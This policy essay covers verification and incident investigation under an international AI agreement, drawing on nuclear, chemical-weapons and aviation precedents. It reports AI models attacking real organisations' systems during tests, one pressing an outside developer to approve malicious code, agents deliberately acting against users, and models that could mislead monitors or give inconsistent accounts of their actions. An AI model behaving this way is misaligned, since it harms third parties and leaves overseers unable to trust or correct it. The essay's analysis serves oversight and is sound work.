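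A state that wants a rival's model weights would probably find it easier to hack the company or recruit an employee than to steal them during a supervised visit. Inspection still adds to the risk, so the body should employ its own inspectors, let the host examine equipment before it enters, and accept tips from intelligence agencies without giving them anything in return. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from a challenge inspection team. A similar rule for AI would often exclude both Americans and Chinese, who make up a large share of the world's AI experts, so the body would first have to train inspectors from other countries.

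Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about access, verification and security could undermine the AI safety talks agreed at the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi.

### What must always be public

Secrecy can also hide failures. In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown that exposed weaknesses in its design. The Soviet authorities kept the details from operators of similar reactors, including those at Chernobyl, where the same type of reactor exploded in 1986. AI companies have commercial reasons to be just as secretive. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that suppliers can obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties by claiming that even basic facts about how a system works are trade secrets.

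The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, keeps its criticisms of an accounting firm's quality controls out of the public report for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problem in that time, the criticism stays secret. If it doesn't, the PCAOB publishes it. This gives the firm a strong reason to act, and customers eventually learn about the firms that didn't.

A verification body should adopt that rule and publish the following after every inspection, without giving the host a veto:

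- the exact claim, the version of the test and the period covered
- the dates, the level of access, who paid, and any ties between the inspectors and the host
- the verdict, including a verdict that the inspectors could not tell
- each refusal of access, described by category, and whether the host's alternative answered the question
- a statement like METR's on whether the findings depend on withheld evidence

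None of this would help a rival build a model. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that companies could safely publish much more, because frontier companies in the United States and China already understand most industry-level technical measurements, and publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. That is plausible for general trends but less so for a company's newest methods, which the argument doesn't cover.

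### When the finding itself is dangerous

In tests of models they had not released, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which the internet relies. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, published by Anthropic (2026), they said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the American post-quantum standards (newer methods designed to resist quantum computers), and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

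Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication helped researchers without giving criminals anything to exploit.

The December findings affect systems in use, and for days the public got only fragments of information. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum methods immediately, while a separate government statement the same day denied any "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). Bitcoin's price plunged. With little information available, rumours spread that banks might be days or weeks from being vulnerable, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI,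 Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

Officials did not say which systems were affected, but a clue also leaked. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These are the two main families of methods computers use to set up secure connections. His comment gives an attacker a good idea of where to look, even if he was only being cautious.

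Software companies commonly get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. That deadline makes little sense here, because a patch can't fix a flaw in the mathematics, and replacing the affected systems takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but a small hospital or a poor country's tax office will take much longer.

A verification body could still have offered something between silence and full disclosure. Outsiders could not check the companies' assurance that there was no immediate threat, and governments without a briefing could not judge how fast to act. A few cryptographers from countries acceptable to Washington could have read the findings on American premises and answered agreed questions, such as which kinds of system to replace first. The companies could also have published cryptographic commitments to their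 technical reports, so that anyone could later check whether the December statement had been accurate. The body would have published a date for reviewing what remained secret, and would not have held a copy of the attack.

If Prince's advice is right, the findings also matter for verification, because the signatures on chip reports and many zero-knowledge proofs rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. A state that could break it might forge a report showing that its chips ran only permitted work. The body should therefore require post-quantum signatures from the start and not rely on old chip reports unless it has already recorded their cryptographic fingerprints.

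## Reporting and investigating incidents across borders

When an AI system causes harm abroad, the victims are in one country and most of the records that would explain the incident are on the supplier's computers in another. Somebody has to report the incident before those records disappear, and an investigator needs the right to examine them. In late 2026, legal reporting duties were national or regional and mainly covered disasters, and outside researchers usually investigated only when a supplier invited them. The signatories of the Paris Declaration promised to strengthen incident reporting but did not appoint an investigator.

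### Incidents and near misses

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines incidents as events in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. That definition excludes a model's escape from a test if nobody is harmed. A verification body would want such escapes reported too, because the next one might do damage. It could sort incidents into three grades, with the illustrative deadlines below.

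| Grade | Meaning | Example | First report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | An AI system contributed to a death, a serious injury or the loss of an essential service | An agent disables a hospital's computers | 24 hours |
| Escape | An AI system acted on other people's computers without permission, copied its own weights or hid its actions from its monitors | A model under test enters a real company's network | 72 hours |
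| Near miss | Harm or escape would have followed if one more safeguard had failed or luck had been worse | A sealed test turns out to have an open internet connection, which the model does not use | 30 days, in confidence |

Staff often don't know at first whether a model caused an incident. The reporting deadline should run from when they have reason to suspect it did, because otherwise a supplier could delay its report by delaying its inquiry.

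### Who had to report in late 2026

Reporting duties for frontier models were in force in the EU and California in December 2026. New York's duties start on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same start date for Illinois.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" |
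| EU Code of Practice | Suppliers that signed the safety chapter, to the same authorities | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, to the state's emergency office | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
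| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same kind of developer, to an office in the financial regulator | The same definition as California's | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Frontier developers, to the state | Incidents that could cause harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |

Capitol News Illinois is the source for the Illinois deadlines. The European code also requires a supplier to send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Act separately requires suppliers of systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to report incidents to national authorities.

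California's definition is much narrower than it sounds. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
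- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A model that deceived someone outside the company that built it would not meet the last condition. In the British test described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 pressed a software developer outside Anthropic to approve malicious code. Most Claude models released in 2026 also fall below the law's compute threshold, so California only encourages Anthropic to report incidents involving them.

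A foreign government may never see the reports. SB 53 lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention other countries. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and officials may redact trade secrets from the copies that legislators receive. New York will have more freedom to share reports, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which might include a foreign regulator.

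### When several laws cover one event

Suppose an agent running on a large Californian model gets out of control and disables a hospital network in Germany, and a patient dies. The supplier and the hospital both learn that the model was involved at noon on Monday 1 March 2027.

- By Tuesday noon, the supplier must alert a suitable authority if other patients are in imminent danger. The hospital owes German cybersecurity officials an early warning under a separate EU law.
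- By Wednesday, the supplier must report to the AI Office if the disruption is serious and irreversible.
- By Thursday, it must report to New York and Illinois. If patients' data leaked, the hospital must tell the data protection authority.
- By 11 March, the AI Office must have a report about the death.
- By 16 March, the supplier must report to California, where it built the model.

The supplier's Tuesday filing will probably be partly wrong, and by mid-month six offices may hold different versions. Each law allows or requires corrections, but none provides a number for the event that would let a German official match the hospital's report with the one in New York.

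American legislators have tried to reduce the duplication. California and New York can let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of their own. In Illinois, the federal rule would also have to match the state's requirements on risk assessment and outside audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These provisions don't reduce duplication with European reports, and the RAISE Act's duties expressly apply in addition to those under other laws.

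A verification body could accept one form, give the incident a number and forward the form to every authority entitled to it. The supplier would have to file by the shortest applicable deadline and could make later corrections in a single record. The governments concerned would first have to agree that filing with the body satisfied their own laws.

### From the alert to the follow-up

In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires each party to notify other states of a nuclear accident that could affect them. An AI agreement would need the same duty to notify, a contact in each state, and staff on call at the verification body day and night.

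The body's first act after an alert should be to order the supplier, the host of the chips and the victims to stop deleting records. Within hours, the supplier files fingerprints of the following:

- the exact weights, instructions, tools, filters and software
- complete transcripts, including the model's written reasoning and the random numbers that the software used
- network logs, alerts from monitors and staff messages about the event

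Storing a model's weights costs very little. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. But companies discard intermediate versions of a model, and an incident may involve one of those. Logs also need protection from the models. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour and recommended treating monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

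The supplier may have to stop the model at the same time. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends pausing access through the affected route while staff check whether they can reliably reproduce the behaviour. Switching off the computers may erase evidence held in memory, so someone should copy it first unless the delay would endanger people.

An outsider should then lead the investigation. As the same essay points out, the company can reach the technical evidence fastest but is under commercial and political pressure to produce a coherent story. Its engineers should help with the investigation but not decide what the evidence means.

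In July 2026, METR published a list of the access an outside investigator needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the list includes running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper inquiry, the company would retrain a model without parts of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts.

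METR got much less time at OpenAI that summer, after the company's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three researchers spent six days on the premises instead of the planned two, after OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time because it had found gaps in the transcripts supplied. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, excluded its own response to the incident and could redact anything not already public. METR took no payment and said that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those the report noted. It stood by its conclusions but admitted that its fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again had affected its judgements in drafting and editing. An investigator with a treaty right of access would have less reason for that fear,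 because its access would not depend on an invitation.

Once they have access, investigators reconstruct the event by putting the supplier's, the host's and the victims' logs on a single timeline. Contradictions between the logs can help them find the supplier's mistakes, because the victims have no reason to make the same ones. If someone was running an open-weight model on their own computers, the supplier has no logs, so investigators depend on the host's and the victims'.

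The timeline shows what the model did but not why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model was misaligned, since the model may have had a harmless reason. A model that misunderstood its instructions may need only clearer ones, but one that deliberately evades controls will probably get round a simple fix. Investigators can test such explanations by rerunning the preserved model with one detail changed.

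They then address each recommendation to a named company or authority, which has to reply by a set date. A year later, the body should repeat the test on the supplier's current model and publish whether the problem remains.

### What aviation settled in advance

States have long had agreed rules on who investigates an air crash, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The rules give every state likely to hold evidence a role in the investigation.

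| State | Role in an air investigation | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Opens the investigation and normally leads it | Where the affected people or computers are |
| Registry | Sends a representative, and leads if the crash was outside any state's territory | Where the supplier registered the model |
| Operator | Sends a representative | Where the company using the agent is based |
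| Design | Sends a representative, who may bring the designer's engineers | Where the developer trained the model |
| Manufacture | Sends a representative | Where the data centre that ran the model is |

Representatives can examine the wreckage, question witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and comment on the draft report. The lead state should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if it can.

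After the Boeing 737 MAX crash near Addis Ababa in March 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation, France read the flight recorders, and American investigators took part because the plane was designed in the United States. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022. The American and French investigators agreed that Boeing's flight-control software had played a central part, but they thought the report neglected the crew's performance, and they published their objections. Ethiopia was thus able to lead an inquiry into a more powerful country's product, and readers could see where the experts disagreed.

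The "state of occurrence" is harder to identify for an AI incident than for an aircraft crash, because an agent can enter computers in ten countries in an hour, and most of the evidence will be in an eleventh. The affected states could choose one of themselves to lead the investigation, and the verification body could appoint a lead if they failed to agree within, say, three days. The developer's state should have a representative but should not lead alone, because it may want to protect its company.

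An Annex 13 investigation aims only to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Police and courts work separately. Investigators may not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. In the United States, lawyers can't use the accident board's report in a suit for damages. An AI body could similarly protect staff interviews and its own analysis. It shouldn't protect the supplier's original logs in this way, because a company could then keep evidence from a court by handing it to the investigators.

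### The cost of naming a culprit

Aviation investigations separate causes from blame, which is harder to do when someone caused the harm deliberately. The OPCW's fact-finding missions in Syria, which began in 2014, had no mandate to say who had used chemical weapons. This made the missions easier for Syria to accept, but it also meant that their reports could not name the attacker, even when an attack was unmistakable.

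In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017. In June 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify perpetrators itself.

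The Douma attack of 7 April 2018 went through both procedures. The fact-finders reached the site two weeks later and in March 2019 reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. The new Investigation and Identification Team named the Syrian air force in January 2023, almost five years after the attack. Syria refused to deal with this team, and Russia rejected its authority. The organisation had long worked mostly by consensus, but its members were now voting on its investigations, its budget and Syria's rights as a member.

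Naming the attackers gave other governments something to act on, so it may have been justified despite the drawbacks. For AI, separate teams make sense. A technical team would report what the system did, which model it was and which safeguards failed. If the evidence suggested that a government had ordered an attack, a different team with its own mandate would investigate that. Without this separation, every state might treat an ordinary request for logs as the start of an accusation.

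### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and in August staff found a fourth that dated from January.

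On the published facts, none of the four incidents was a critical safety incident under California's law. Nobody was killed or injured, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. If they counted as serious cybersecurity breaches under the European code, the five-day reporting deadline for the first three passed on 29 July. The deadlines run from when the supplier discovers an incident, so a supplier that never searched its records would not have missed any. A reporting law should therefore also require suppliers to search their records for incidents.

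In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed. In its revised account, it found two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness.

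Most of the evidence came from rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts with details changed. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw single pieces of the same evidence, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Claude Opus 4.7 had understood that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

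An unreleased research model had stopped by itself after realising that its target was real. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. In repeated runs, however, the model usually continued, so the first result may have been chance. A model that continues 80% of the time still stops in one run out of five, so a single transcript isn't enough to tell whether a model usually stops or usually continues. Nobody could have found this out if Anthropic had deleted that version of the model.

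| Question | Who held the evidence | What an outside investigator would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the internet connection open? | Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests | Network settings and the messages between the two companies |
| What damage did the models do? | The affected organisations | Their logs, and permission to contact them |
| Were there other incidents? | Anthropic | An inventory of all transcripts, and control over how to search them |
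| Would the models do it again? | Only Anthropic | The exact versions, including unreleased ones, and computers to run them on |
| Did training cause it? | Only Anthropic | The training data and records, and possibly new training runs |

Anthropic did not find a single root cause in its training. It found that biased reasoning had decreased in newer models and thinks changes to training explain this, but outsiders cannot test that explanation without the data.

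Questioning the model is a poor substitute for examining independent records. Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about its actions, and it admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Some of Anthropic's new monitoring software would also have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning misled it into treating the environment as simulated. Investigators should therefore check the company's alerts against network records that the model did not write.

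In September Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The terms are far better than those METR had at OpenAI. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. A shared record could have shown the companies whether these cases had a common cause, such as badly isolated tests.

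### Why suppliers stay silent

A supplier that reports an incident may lose customers and give lawyers evidence against it. If reporting would cost it $50 million and an unreported incident has a 10% chance of coming out, silence is cheaper on average unless exposure would cost more than $500 million ($50 million ÷ 0.1). New York can fine a supplier at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so the fine would make almost no difference. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would cut the $500 million threshold to $100 million, which is one reason reporting works better alongside inspections. California has no such inspections. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement there will depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

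In its pilot assessment of four companies, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Most of these incidents probably did no serious harm, so few laws would have required the companies to report them.

Airlines learned the value of such reports after a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington in December 1974 and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

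The American aviation regulator then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names before sharing anything. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

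An AI scheme could copy most of this. An office separate from the inspectors would receive reports and should accept them from individual engineers and outside testers as well as from companies. Testers need better protection. Irregular's staff, for example, were well placed to notice an open connection in a test they had built, but SB 53 does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

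Removing names from reports would protect frontier suppliers less well than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier suppliers, so a rival could often guess which one had filed a report. The office could wait until several companies had reported the same weakness before publishing it, unless others were in immediate danger.

Confidentiality must also not prevent victims from learning about an incident. If a model has entered somebody's computers, the supplier should have to tell the owner at once, even if the public never learns the supplier's name. The organisations that Anthropic reached in July could not have known to change their passwords until somebody told them.

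## Judging the evidence and responding to a breach

Inspectors and investigators collect logs, meter readings, test scores and interview notes, which rarely all support the same conclusion, so the verification body has to decide what they prove. One claim described earlier was that for three months the 10,000 chips at one site only answered users' requests with registered model M, or stood idle. The body could reach any of four findings on that claim.

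| Finding | When the body would reach it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The evidence supports the claim to the agreed standard | The re-run sample matches the logs, and the operator has explained every power alarm |
| Not confirmed | The operator did not supply the evidence or access it owed | A month of logs is missing, or inspectors could not enter one hall |
| Inconclusive | The operator cooperated, but the evidence does not settle the question | The alarms could have come from training or from large batches of requests |
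| Breached | The evidence shows, to the agreed standard, that the claim is false | Network records and a re-run show that 2,000 chips were training an unregistered model |

The body needs separate findings of "not confirmed" and "inconclusive" so that an operator that withholds its logs doesn't get the same result as one that cooperates fully. Otherwise, operators would lose nothing by withholding them. Honest companies lose logs too, so the body should first set a deadline for producing them or an acceptable substitute. It could then treat continued refusal as a breach of the duty to cooperate.

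### How sure the body has to be

International fact-finding usually applies the balance of probabilities, according to Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*. A breach need only be more likely than not, which is a far lower standard than a criminal court requires. The negotiators of the IAEA's standard agreement still thought inspectors were unlikely ever to prove that a state had diverted material to weapons, so they allowed the agency's board to report a state if the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. A state that keeps inspectors out can therefore be in breach even if nobody establishes what it was hiding.

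The board can't treat everything unexplained as a violation, though. It must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, and Carlson argues that the agency has to investigate any reasonable explanation seriously. A state that fails to declare something has to show that the omission was innocent. South Korea and Egypt both failed to declare nuclear material or activities in the 2000s. The board considered these breaches very serious but did not find either country in non-compliance. Poor training and weak national regulators partly explained the breaches in both cases.

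An AI agreement could set a higher standard of proof for more serious consequences. Reasonable suspicion would be enough for an extra inspection, but withdrawing a certificate would require proof on the balance of probabilities, and cutting off a country's supply of chips would require a probability nearer 90%.

### What an alarm proves

Suppose that 5% of registered sites are in breach, and that a check catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. Of 1,000 sites, 50 are in breach and the check flags 45 of them. It also flags 47.5 of the 950 compliant sites, on average. The chance that a flagged site is really in breach is:

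45 ÷ (45 + 47.5) ≈ 49%

A single alarm from a fairly accurate check thus falls just short of the balance of probabilities, because there are 19 honest sites for every dishonest one. Now suppose that inspectors run a second, independent check of the same quality on the flagged sites. It flags 40.5 of the 45 that are in breach but only about 2.4 of the 47.5 that are not:

40.5 ÷ (40.5 + 2.4) ≈ 94%

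These results depend heavily on how common cheating is, which nobody knows.

| Share of sites in breach | Chance of a breach after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 5% | 49% | 94% |
| 20% | 82% | 99% |

If an American official assumes that a fifth of Chinese sites are cheating and a Chinese official assumes that 1% are, they could honestly disagree about what the same alarm shows. It would therefore be better for the agreement to base a finding on specified evidence, such as two alarms of different kinds and no satisfactory explanation, than on a probability of cheating.

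The 94% figure also holds only if the two checks go wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose both are power meters, and half of the first meter's false alarms come from large batches of requests, which look like training to any power meter. The second meter would flag all those sites too. About 25 compliant sites would then set off both alarms instead of 2.4, and the chance of a breach would fall to 62%. If the second meter always repeated the first one's result, the chance would stay at 49%.

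Human sources can fail in the same way. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that four sources had reported mobile germ-weapons laboratories in Iraq. An American commission later found that nearly all the intelligence on the laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

The second check should therefore measure something different, for example by re-running a sample of jobs after a power alarm. Requiring two alarms lets more breaches through, since both checks raise an alarm in only 81% of breaches. The body could open an inquiry after one alarm and require a second only for a formal finding.

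### Who decides, and who may answer

According to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, the agency normally sends a state the results of each inspection within 60 days, including any unresolved discrepancies, and internal committees review the findings of its evaluations. An AI body would need to complete the same steps within days. The operator should see the evidence against it, except anything that would identify a source, and its reply should be published with the finding. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues should also be able to publish their reasons, as the American and French investigators did after the Ethiopian air crash.

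Technical staff should establish what happened, and governments should decide what to do about it. If the staff also chose the punishment, governments would press them to adjust their measurements. If governments wrote the technical findings, they could clear their allies. Under the IAEA's statute, the work is divided as follows:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general.
2. The director general passes the report to the board, on which 35 governments sit.
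3. If the board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
4. The board reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.
5. If the state does not put things right in a reasonable time, the board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials.

The agency can also suspend a persistent offender's membership rights, but only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country.

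The division is less clear in practice. In 2003 the United States pressed the agency's staff to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, hoping to trigger a referral, while France, Germany and Britain wanted to negotiate first. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) describes how the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, took legal advice and wrote of "breaches" instead. The board has also improvised, reporting Romania and Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The council took no action.

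An AI body could remove some of this pressure by requiring its staff to choose one of the four findings. Its council of governments would then decide whether a breach was significant and how to respond. The council could overturn the staff's finding only by a large majority and with published reasons. Governments would still lobby the staff, but they could no longer argue over which word triggers a referral.

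### Iran, twice

The board has found Iran in non-compliance twice, with very different results. Kerr reported in *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* that the first finding, on 24 September 2005, passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and that the board held back a referral to the Security Council to give Iran another chance. It made the referral in February 2006. The Security Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, then imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in a deal that suspended the sanctions. The procedure had worked, in that a technical finding led to sanctions and eventually to an agreement, but this took almost ten years.

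The board made its second finding on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to Kayhan Life's *Atomic Watchdog Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-proliferation Obligations*. The resolution cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons (IAEA, 2026). Iran suspended cooperation and has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites.

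The board referred the case on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports a vote of 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions and describes action by the Security Council as unlikely. Russia and China said the referral had no legal basis, and Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring the UN sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the council's 15 members supported it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. At a council meeting in October, the agency's director general urged Iran to grant access immediately, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

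Iran's refusal of access was not hard to establish, and about as many governments voted against Iran in 2026 as in 2005. The main difference was that Russia and China had abstained in 2005. Opposition from major powers would be a greater obstacle for AI, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, and both countries have vetoes on the Security Council. Referring either of them to the Council would therefore achieve little.

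### How good verification has to be

In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze gave arms control a practical standard. Verification is good enough if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. It can meet this standard even if it misses small violations or the start of a large one.

In 1977 the IAEA's advisers put numbers on a similar idea, proposing values for the amount of nuclear material that matters, the time available to detect its loss, the chance of detecting it and the chance of a false alarm. They called the values provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. The time limits depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to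 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

For a forbidden training run, the equivalent condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop it < time until the breach pays off

A site with 100,000 chips needs about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the first alarm comes after three days, the second check takes four days, the operator has five days to reply, the council takes three days to decide, and the operator takes one day to shut the job down. The body could then stop the run after 16 days, 13 days before it would have finished. If a dangerous model needed only 10²⁵ operations, the developer would finish training it in about three days, before the second check had begun. At the pace of the latest Iranian referral, even a site with 10,000 chips would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations months before the case reached the Security Council.

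Late detection is also worse for AI than in the nuclear case. Inspectors can seal or remove diverted uranium, but a developer can copy a finished model. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a system that detects a training run only after the model is finished provides "information, not a warning".

The agreement could allow the body to pause a suspicious run after the first alarm, before the body has reached a finding. Without this power, a forbidden run could continue throughout the time allowed for the operator's right of reply. On the figures above, about half of these pauses would affect honest operators. The harm would be tolerable if the operator could save the half-trained model, use the chips for permitted work during the pause and resume within two weeks. The body might also have to compensate operators it had wrongly paused.

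### Three inspections or seven

Even with numbers like these, a government has to decide how much risk it will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were necessary because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not scientific results. The negotiators had other disagreements too, and they failed to agree on a complete ban. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, and the two countries went on to conduct well over a thousand of them.

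Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, draws three warnings from such episodes for an American-Chinese agreement on declaring large training runs. One is that evidence of compliance and military or commercial secrets often come from the same place. A missile silo is easy to tell apart from civilian industry, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons. A computing cluster lies somewhere between the two. Inspectors who check how a cluster is used may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips.

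Daley also warns that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. A government also has to consider what a rival could infer by using future AI systems on stored data.

What counts as "adequate" verification is decided politically, so opponents of a deal can keep demanding more. During the nuclear test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the ones that would help most.

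These problems can form a loop. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and critics use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. The loop is plausible but not inevitable, because information barriers can provide more assurance without more access. However, Daley notes that recent work on minimal disclosure covers only six narrow tasks and does not address a determined state. Daley recommends that a panel both sides trust test proposed ways of cheating and publish how likely they are to work. Critics who demanded more access would then have to show that the gap they feared was real.

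Panda (2026) likewise argues in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon, that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Panda and McKeon, who both come from the nuclear field, recognise that governments find this hard, because the greater the possible harm, the harder it is to dismiss an unlikely scenario. They also say that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

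Applied to AI, their advice would mean designing checks around breaches that are plausible and significant. A body that looked for hidden runs of 10²⁶ operations might succeed, but one that had to exclude every hidden run of 10²³ would need access to thousands of ordinary businesses and would still fail. Nobody knows how much computing a decisive advantage would take, and the amount is falling, so the body should review the size of breach it aims to catch at least once a year.

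### Is a weak check worse than none?

Critics say imperfect verification gives false assurance, because a government that trusts a clean report may stop looking. This happened to some extent with Iraq before 1991. The objection is a good reason to state the limits of every finding. The IAEA does this by reserving its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for countries that have an Additional Protocol and where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

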